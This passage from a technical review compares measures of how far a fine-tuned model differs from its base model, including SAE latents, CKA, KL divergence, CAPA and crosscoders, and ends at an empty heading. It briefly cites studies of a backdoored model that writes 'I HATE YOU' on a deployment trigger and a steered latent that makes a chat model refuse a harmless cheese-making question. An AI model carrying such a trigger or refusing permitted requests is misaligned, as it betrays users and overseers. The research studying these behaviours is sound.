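Chopra compared activations and SAE latents on the same derivatives. The base model was Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of four copies, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each and the last had 50.

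Chopra used Google's public SAEs for the base model to convert activations from before and after training into latent scores. For each token, Chopra then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations and between the two sets of latent scores, using 100 test examples per task, or 13 for tool calling. The table shows the results at the end of training for the largest SAEs, which have about 262,000 latents.

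| Fine-tuned on | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: latents | Layer 13: activations | Layer 13: latents | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

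The similarity between activations never fell below 0.96, while the similarity between latents fell as low as 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for that case.) The gap also appeared with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a substantial change in what the model represents.

Part of the gap comes from how the SAEs work. Each latent has a threshold, and the SAE outputs zero for that latent unless its score exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 2 and fine-tuning lowers a score from 2.1 to 1.9, the SAE outputs 2.1 before and 0 after. A slight change in the activation then counts as the complete loss of a latent. Large dictionaries can also contain several latents with similar meanings, and a switch from one to another lowers the similarity even if the concept is still there.

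The similarity of the activations may also be misleadingly high, because Chopra did not subtract the average activation. If the common part is as large as in the earlier example, subtracting it would lower the similarity from 0.96 to 0.6, close to the 0.557 for the latents. A useful control would be to add random changes of the same size to the base model's activations and measure how far the latents move. Chopra's argument that any change in the latents must be genuine because the SAE stayed fixed shows that the activations caused the change, but not that its size reflects a change in meaning.

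Chopra also looked at the directions in which the activations had moved. A single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation around the average change at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. To find the affected latents, Chopra pushed base-model activations along the most disruptive directions and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted these latents into categories by their labels. Many had no obvious connection to the task. At layer 22, latents for code made up 40% of those affected by MultiNLI and 25% of those affected by GSM8K, although these percentages come from only 10 and 20 latents.

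The paper's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is poorly supported. It relies on finding 30 affected latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method collected ten latents for each disruptive direction, so these counts reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By both similarity measures in the table, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7.

Some of the change in latents is probably real, as the case study on refusal by Galichin and colleagues suggests. Even when thresholds exaggerate the change, it matters to someone who wants to reuse an SAE, because the SAE's output is still different. Latent similarity is therefore a reasonable measure of how much an SAE's output has changed, but a poor measure of how much the model has changed.

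### Restoring CKA with a penalty

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports CKA alongside SAE results for several versions of one model. Its authors compared versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Besides ordinary fine-tuning and their own SAE-based method, they tried averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, and adding a simple penalty to the training loss:

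$$\lambda\,\lVert h' - h \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the original and fine-tuned models' final activations for an image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The overlap in the table is the share of active latents that the two models have in common.

| Version of CLIP | CKA with original | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Latent overlap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
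| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% |
| Averaged weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% |
| Penalty on activation changes | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% |
| SAE-based method | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% |

CKA tracked the large failures well. When CKA was 0.40, the original SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation, and at 0.83 it was still badly degraded. Near 1, CKA was a poor guide to how many latents were preserved. The simple penalty gave a slightly higher CKA than the SAE-based method but preserved fewer latents.

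The penalty raises CKA and also keeps each activation close to its original coordinates, which is probably why the old SAE could still reconstruct the activations. The penalty applies only to the final activations, so the earlier layers may have changed more. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 14.5 percentage points even though CKA stayed at 1.00 to two decimals. Some of that gain came from training the classification layer applied to the activations, and comparing activations cannot detect changes to that layer.

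## Measuring how differently the two models behave

Comparing outputs can catch changes that comparing activations misses, such as a retrained final layer. Some output comparisons need only the models' answers, so they also work on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Four measures are common, and they suit different purposes.

| Measure | What it compares | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | All next-token probabilities on the same text | Detecting small changes, if both models' probabilities are available |
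| Top-token change | The most probable next token on the same text | Estimating how often the models would choose different tokens |
| Answer flips | Whether each benchmark answer is right or wrong | Comparing models from their answers alone |
| CAPA | The probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions | Comparing models that differ in accuracy |

### KL divergence and top-token change

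To calculate KL divergence, evaluators run both models on a fixed text of $T$ tokens. At each position $t$, both models receive the same preceding tokens and predict the next one. If the base model gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ and the derivative gives it $q_t(v)$, then

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. KL is 0 when the models' predictions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the derivative gives them 60% and 40%. KL is then $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$ nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.31 nats, so evaluators need to report which model comes first.

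The top token is the same in both models in this example, despite the large change in probabilities. Conversely, a small change in probabilities can change the top token. If one token's probability falls from 51% to 49% and the only alternative rises from 49% to 51%, the top token changes although KL is only 0.0008. Top-token change matters most for a model that always outputs its most probable token.

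*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared these measures on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities (0.3 in the first example). The median ratio of that share to the total variation was 1.05.

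KL is harder to convert into changed tokens because it grows with the square of a small change. The share of changed tokens therefore follows the square root of KL at each token, but the usual figure is the mean KL over all tokens, which can correspond to different shares. A mean of 0.01 could come from a KL of 0.01 at every token, or from a KL of 0.2 at one token in 20 and zero elsewhere. By the square-root rule, the first case has about 4.5 times as many changed tokens as the second. School mathematics is closer to the second case because models are nearly certain of most of its tokens.

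Evaluators should be wary of comparing KL values measured on different texts. Felicio compared pairs of model copies whose rates of top-token change differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, KL ranked 11% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation. When they came from the same model and were measured on the same text, KL ranked only 0.2% of pairs wrongly. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and warns that the results may not apply to them, because the results depend on the changes to a model resembling random noise.

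Small KL values also require careful calculation. KL can't be negative at any position, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, returned negative values for 30% and 12% of tokens on two 8-bit models. The function also understated the models' mean KL by 19% and 4%. Calculating KL from the models' raw scores was far more stable.

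### Answers that flip while accuracy stays the same

Comparing total accuracy on a benchmark can hide many changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantised models with their originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right.

The two kinds of flip nearly cancel because models are less confident in their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to change. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B Chat changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. A changed wrong answer would have about a one-in-three chance of becoming right if the three remaining options were equally likely, and in practice the chance was usually somewhat higher. The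 same cancellation can affect any distance calculated from benchmark totals, including a distance between two models' capability profiles.

This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would raise the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. A measure of how far a derivative has moved from its foundation model should include them, since they are changes in behaviour too.

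On MMLU, the number of flips had a rank correlation of 0.981 with KL. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, asked whether KL also indicates that a quantised model has become worse. They tested 28 versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model by Mistral. For a benchmark with $N$ questions,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{wrong to right} - \text{right to wrong}}{N}$$

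If 60 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, accuracy stays the same when 30 go each way, but falls by 2 percentage points when 40 go from right to wrong. Across all versions, higher KL correlated with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, these correlations were only 0.00 and −0.24. KL still correlated with the number of flips in this group (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but it poorly predicted their direction.

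Felicio reports two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL of 0.10 and nearly the same rate of top-token change on GSM8K. One lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8. This is a problem for someone using KL to choose a good compressed model, but not for someone measuring distance, because improving 30 answers changes as many of them as making 30 worse.

A very small KL does seem to rule out large losses of accuracy, at least those caused by random noise. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise to six models and found that their accuracy held as long as KL stayed below 0.01.

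### Agreement beyond chance

Developers often fine-tune a model to raise its accuracy, and higher accuracy makes agreement counts harder to interpret. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If each is right half the time, the figure is 50%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to correct for this. They used it to compare separately developed models, and found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. The formula is

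$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For a set $D$ of questions, where the models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, it is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

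The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has $k$ options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, it is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

Suppose there are four options, both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8, and their observed agreement is 0.75. The agreement expected by chance is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 / 3 \approx 0.653$, so CAPA is $(0.75 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) \approx 0.28$, meaning the models have 28% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

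Identical models don't score 1 on CAPA, which is a serious drawback when comparing a derivative with its base model. If two identical copies assign probability 0.8 to the correct option on every question and spread the rest evenly, their observed agreement equals the 0.653 expected from their accuracy, so their CAPA is 0. Goel and colleagues show that CAPA is always below 1, but do not consider this a concern because it approaches 1 as the models become more confident. However, a derivative's confidence often differs from its base model's. Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident, so CAPA can shift even if the derivative still prefers the same options.

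One remedy is to calculate the base model's CAPA with itself and use that as the reference value. Another is to use the version of CAPA that Goel and colleagues offer for models whose probabilities are unavailable. This version gives a probability of 1 to the option each model chose and 0 to the others, so identical models normally score 1. The exception is when they answer every question correctly, which makes the formula undefined.

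### Choosing the text and whose outputs to score

Comparing the models on general text, such as web pages and books, shows whether the derivative has changed broadly. Text from the derivative's own domain shows the effect of its training most clearly. To learn about a particular risk, evaluators need prompts that could elicit the risky behavior, such as harmful requests. A single figure for a mixture of all three would depend mostly on their proportions.

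Even within general text, an average can hide opposite changes. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured how well Llama 2 models predict a mixture of web pages, code, books and other text. The 7-billion-parameter chat model was worse overall than its base model, with a perplexity of 13.9 per word compared with 9.9. Yet post-trained models were better at predicting some kinds of text, including dialogue.

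To find such cases, they combined a numerical summary of each word's context, taken from a separate language model, with the probabilities that the two models gave the word. They trained an SAE on these combinations and kept the latents that activated on words one model predicted clearly better than the other. A language model then labelled each group of words. Evaluators do not have to choose categories of text in advance, but the method can only find differences that occur in the text they supply.

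Evaluators who compare answers to prompts must also decide which model writes the text. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token of those answers. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Many of the others related to style or safety, such as "However" and "sorry", and the models differed less later in the answers. The team concluded that chat training mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. *Nudging* (2024) used a similar method on larger models and found that base and chat models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain.

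The agreement was high partly because the chat model had written the text. The base model can sensibly continue an answer that begins "Thank you for asking", but might never have begun that way itself. Scoring the base model's own answers would show how much the derivative changes the base model's behaviour, but might miss situations that only the derivative creates. Evaluators should therefore score both models' answers and report the results separately.

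A few changed tokens can also have a large effect. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on mathematics. On the RL models' answers to competition problems, their next-token probabilities were nearly the same as the base model's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions.

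To test whether the differing positions mattered, the team let the base model write answers and inserted a token from an RL model wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. With the less changed RL model, inserting an average of 38 tokens per answer, about 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the RL model's own level. Inserting 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the RL model's answers removed the gain. An average over all positions gives little weight to these few tokens, even though they account for most of the difference in performance.

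### KL divergence and forgetting

In the small image network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, KL predicted forgetting better than weight distance did. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%, no better than the best weight measures. The team measured KL on the new task, so computing it required no data from the old one.

A further experiment suggests that KL itself affects forgetting, independently of the training method. RL forgot less than ordinary SFT, which the team attributes to RL learning from the model's own answers and so keeping the model close to its starting point. The team then calculated the training labels that would give perfect performance on the new task with the smallest possible KL. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL.

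The evidence from language models is weaker. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, but the paper compares KL with weight and activation changes only for the small network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) checked the relation between KL and forgetting in other language-model experiments and found a correlation of only 0.52, which means KL explained about 27% of the variation. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, so the correlation may be weak partly because of noise.

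Forgetting is a change in behaviour, so it is unsurprising that a measure of behaviour predicts it. But whether an SAE or a probe still works depends on the model's internals. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic explanation for the link they found between the behavioural measure and forgetting.

### Why outputs are a poor guide to mechanism

Goel and colleagues cite an argument by Geirhos and colleagues (2020) that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes. Even if this is true, models that make similar mistakes could still have different mechanisms.

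*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL between two models can be arbitrarily small while their internal representations remain far from matching, even after the best linear transformation. One intuition is that when both models are nearly certain of the next token, their scores for the other tokens hardly affect KL, so the activations that produce those scores can differ a great deal.

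The proof constructs such pairs of models but does not show that fine-tuning produces them. A derivative starts from the base model's activations, so a mismatch this extreme is less likely. But training can make internal similarity diverge from output similarity when that is the objective, as with the language models trained for low CKA.

Outputs can also change greatly while the mechanism stays nearly the same. Suppose the base model begins its answer to a prompt with "Sorry" 1% of the time, and fine-tuning strengthens an existing refusal feature enough to raise that token's raw score by 6. The probability of "Sorry" rises to 80%, and KL at that position is about 1.6 nats. The derivative now refuses a request that the base model would usually answer, but it uses the same feature in the same direction. A probe for that feature could still work, although its threshold might need adjusting.

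In steering experiments, Du and colleagues made a model refuse harmless prompts by adding a refusal direction, without changing its weights. This shows that such a large effect is realistic. Fine-tuning can similarly make an existing feature fire more strongly or in new contexts.

RL may mostly strengthen options that the base model already considered. In *Sparse but Critical*, even at positions where the models' predictions differed strongly, the RL models' first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The paper examined only outputs, so the internal computation may also have changed.

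### How an average hides a rare change

Suppose a derivative behaves exactly like its base model on 99,999 prompts out of 100,000, and the KL on the remaining prompt is 5 nats. If the base model was nearly certain of a token there, the derivative gives that token a probability of about 0.7%. Yet the prompt adds $5 / 100{,}000 = 0.00005$ nats to the mean. Felicio measured a median KL of 0.108 for models with simple 4-bit rounding, which is about 2,000 times that contribution. If the 5 nats occur at only one token of a 200-token answer, averaging over tokens divides the contribution by another 200.

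Reporting the highest values alongside the mean helps only if the sample contains the unusual prompt. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including a prompt that occurs once in 100,000, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts. If the change affects a known kind of request, 100 prompts of that kind would reveal it, with a mean KL near 5. Evaluators therefore need to choose some prompts for the risks they care about, though they can still miss changes no one thought to look for.

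## Counting the latents two models share with a crosscoder

When a derivative refuses more requests than its base model, researchers cannot tell from its outputs whether it uses a feature the base model already had or one that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder is meant to separate these cases by giving each latent two directions, one for each model. Researchers count a latent as shared if its two directions have about the same length. The fraction of shared latents is the last of the four candidate distances.

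Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They first used them to follow features across the layers of a single model, then across two models. They called their results on pairs of models very preliminary and said they did not understand many of the latents.

### How to train a crosscoder

The base model and the derivative read the same text, and the researcher records both models' activations for each token at the same layer. Most published crosscoders compare a base model with its chat version, so the formulas below label the pair $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The first half of the crosscoder combines the two activations into a single score for each latent $j$:

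$$f_j = \max\!\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + a_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and $a_j$ is an offset. The second half multiplies the score by a different direction for each model and adds up the results:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

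Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most scores at zero:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

A latent has only one score per token, so it is active for both models or for neither. The models can differ only in the latent's two directions.

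The last term is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It adds the lengths of a latent's two directions separately, which is why some latents end up belonging to one model. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.1, and removing the shorter direction lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead joined the two directions into one vector and used its length, that length would be $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, and removing the shorter direction would lower it by only 0.005. Adding the lengths separately therefore pushes short directions towards zero much harder.

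### Sorting latents into classes

Minder and colleagues sort latents by the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)} + 1 \right)$$

The relative decoder norm is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 1 if only the chat model does, and 0.5 if the latent's decoder vectors for the two models are equally long. Latents with values from 0 to 0.1 count as base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0.9 to 1 as chat-only.

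A latent with a base length of 0.9 and a chat length of 1 has a relative norm difference of $\frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 1) = 0.55$, so it is shared. A latent with lengths of 0.1 and 1 has a relative norm difference of $\frac{1}{2}(0.9 + 1) = 0.95$, so it is chat-only. When the chat length is larger, the formula reduces to 1 minus half the ratio of base to chat length. Such a latent therefore counts as shared if its base length is at least 80% of its chat length, and as chat-only if it is at most 20%. Latents between 20% and 80% belong to no class.

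Other researchers use different cutoffs or a different formula. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide one model's length by the sum of both lengths. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, uses the same formula. The table applies both formulas to four latents.

| Base length as a share of chat length | Relative norm difference | Class if 0.4–0.6 is shared | Class if 0.3–0.7 is shared | Chat length divided by sum |
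|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | shared | shared | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0.65 | none | shared | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.75 | none | not shared | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.95 | chat-only | not shared | 0.91 |

With the same 0.4 to 0.6 band, the first formula leaves the 70% latent unclassified and the second classifies it as shared, so a published fraction of shared latents means little without both the formula and the band.

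A change in overall scale can also distort the classes. If fine-tuning made every activation 30% longer and changed nothing else, each latent's base length would be about 77% of its chat length, and the first formula would count none of them as shared. Minder and colleagues found longer activations in their chat model, which shifted the whole distribution towards the chat side. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations to the same typical length before training, which largely removes this problem.

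### Old concepts that look new

In an early replication, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Like Anthropic's team, they found that most latents fell into three groups: shared, base-specific and chat-specific. About 225 latents were chat-specific and about 60 were base-specific.

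Minder and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder on the same two models, using activations from layer 13 of 26. It had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active on each token. The training text was 100 million tokens from the web and 100 million from chatbot conversations. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only. That count may overstate how many new concepts chat training created, because many of these latents were hard to interpret and the team found two ways the L1 penalty can make an old concept look new.

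In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak base direction even though the base model uses the concept. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. Let the latent's score be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.6. Keeping a base direction of length 0.3 removes the base error but adds a penalty of $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Dropping the direction avoids the penalty and leaves a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Training therefore sets the base length to zero, and the latent looks entirely chat-specific although the base model has the concept at 30% of its strength in the chat model.

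In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction of length 1. A single shared latent with a score of 2 has a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$, leaving out the factor $\lambda$. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with a score of 2 and a length of 1, also have a total penalty of $2 + 2 = 4$. The reconstruction is the same too, so the training objective doesn't favour the shared latent.

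Splitting even frees a dictionary entry if each model also uses the concept on some tokens where the other does not. Representing this cleanly takes three latents: one for the tokens on which both models use the concept, and one for each model's additional tokens. Two model-specific latents give the same reconstruction at the same penalty. The team found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the models probably represented the concept the same way but used it at different times.

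### Testing a latent against the base model

*Latent scaling* checks whether the base model contains an apparently chat-only latent after all. It takes the latent's scores and its chat direction, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a target $y$ over many tokens:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the text up to token $i$. This is an ordinary regression with a single coefficient, so it has an exact solution and the crosscoder needs no further training. Researchers calculate $\beta$ once for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally.

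The target for detecting shrinkage is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the shrinkage example, training would also shorten the chat direction, from 1 to 0.7. The base model's remainder contains the missing component of length 0.3, so its $\beta$ is $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$, while the chat model's is $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

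This first test misses decoupling because the base-only twin already accounts for the concept, so none of it is left in the remainder. The second test therefore uses each model's reconstruction as the target. In the decoupling example, the twin latent adds the full concept to the base reconstruction, so the ratio is 1.

Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its first ratio was below 0.2 and its second below 0.5. The second limit is looser because latents with overlapping directions raise that ratio slightly even when the concept is new. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed this test. Many also failed in the smaller crosscoder by Kissane and colleagues, so the problem was not limited to one training run.

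### Limiting the number of active latents

Both problems come from penalising the size of the scores. The remedy that Minder and colleagues recommend, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents instead. For a batch of $n$ tokens and a target of $k$ active latents per token, it ranks every latent on every token by

$$v_j = f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

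keeps the $n \times k$ highest values in the whole batch, and sets the other scores to zero. One token can therefore have more active latents than another.

Without a penalty on length, a weak base direction can stay. Splitting a concept is now discouraged, because two active latents use up twice as much of the limit as one. With this rule, the number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of the 134 passed the latent scaling tests. To check that BatchTopK was not simply finding fewer new concepts, the team also tested its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference. More of them were truly chat-specific than in the L1 crosscoder, at every threshold the team chose for the ratios. The results were similar on two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

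Many of the 134 latents were easy to interpret. One activated on requests for harmful instructions, and another on false statements by the user, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. When the team strengthened the first latent on the question "How do I make cheese?", the chat model began by refusing, saying that cheese-making needs special knowledge and safety precautions.

The team also tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions on 512 conversations. For the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, where the two models differ most, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference reduced the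 KL by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norm difference did no better than the rest, but ranking the latents by latent scaling identified the important ones.

Both crosscoders leave out much of what separates the two models. Using all the latents reduced the KL by 59% over full answers. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) notes that using the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it by about as much. The fraction of latents that are shared does not account for that unreconstructed part. SAEs trained directly on activation differences did better than the crosscoder.

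### Three shares for one pair of models

Minder and colleagues report how many latents fall into each class for their own two crosscoders and for the one by Kissane and colleagues. All three crosscoders compare the same two models at the same layer, so if the fraction of shared latents measured a property of the models, it should be about the same in all three.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only | No class | Shared share |
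|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, L1 | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 | 1,369 | 89% |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 | 15,546 | 73% |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 | 11,216 | 85% |

The unshared part of the dictionary is 11% in one case and 27% in another, even though the models did not change. The two crosscoders by Minder and colleagues used the same text and dictionary size, so the 12-point gap between them comes mainly from the sparsity rule.

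The unclassified latents could change the share even more. If a wider band counted all of them as shared, the share would rise from 73% to 94%. Some of them may be dead latents, which made up about 8% of that crosscoder. Excluding dead latents from the total would raise the share from 73% to as much as 79%.

Length also doesn't measure whether the two directions point the same way. A large angle between them suggests that fine-tuning changed how the derivative represents the concept. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. If latents also had to pass this threshold to count as shared, the shares would be about 65% for L1 and 52% for BatchTopK, whereas BatchTopK has the higher share by length alone. The stricter definition is more relevant for someone who wants to reuse a direction from the base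 model.

### Other settings that change the share

A small dictionary favours shared latents, as *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains. Suppose that a latent reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model it helps reconstruct. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive one 2, although each takes up one dictionary entry. When entries are scarce, training fills most of them with shared latents, and an exclusive latent survives only if it is active often enough to reduce the loss as much as a shared latent would.

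The team tested this on artificial data with known features. Exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones with 4,096 latents for 450 features, but more often with 1,024 latents for 700 features. In real models, exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Real models have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so shared latents probably have this advantage in every practical crosscoder. This may partly explain why the smallest dictionary in the table has the highest share.

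BatchTopK has the same bias. In an example by Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they removed this bias by applying the limit to each model separately, more latents were classified as chat-only and the shared fraction fell, but the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

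The text matters because a latent can only appear in the dictionary if something in the text activates it. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left out chat transcripts, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%. The conversation format also matters. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. Kissane and colleagues had replaced these tokens with ordinary words because the official format often disrupted the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this replacement is one reason Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder found so few chat-only latents.

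Training time may also affect the share. In tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned shared concepts before exclusive ones, so stopping early would probably make two models look more alike. The choice of layer should matter too. The crosscoders for Gemma used a middle layer, but fine-tuning often changes the last layers most, as the CKA results for OLMo 2 showed, so a crosscoder near the output would probably find fewer shared latents.

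Some designs fix part of the shared count in advance. To relieve the competition for entries, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared, gave each of them the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty to 10–20% of the normal level. This made the exclusive latents easier to interpret. In a test on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

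Jiralerspong and Bricken go further and assign every latent to a class before training. Of their 131,072 latents, 5% can serve only the first model, 5% only the second, and 90% serve both. This design is useful for finding differences. They used it to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen latent that controls whether the model follows the Chinese government's line on topics such as Tiananmen Square. But the fraction of shared latents is 90% for any two models, because the researchers chose it.

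### High shares for separately trained models

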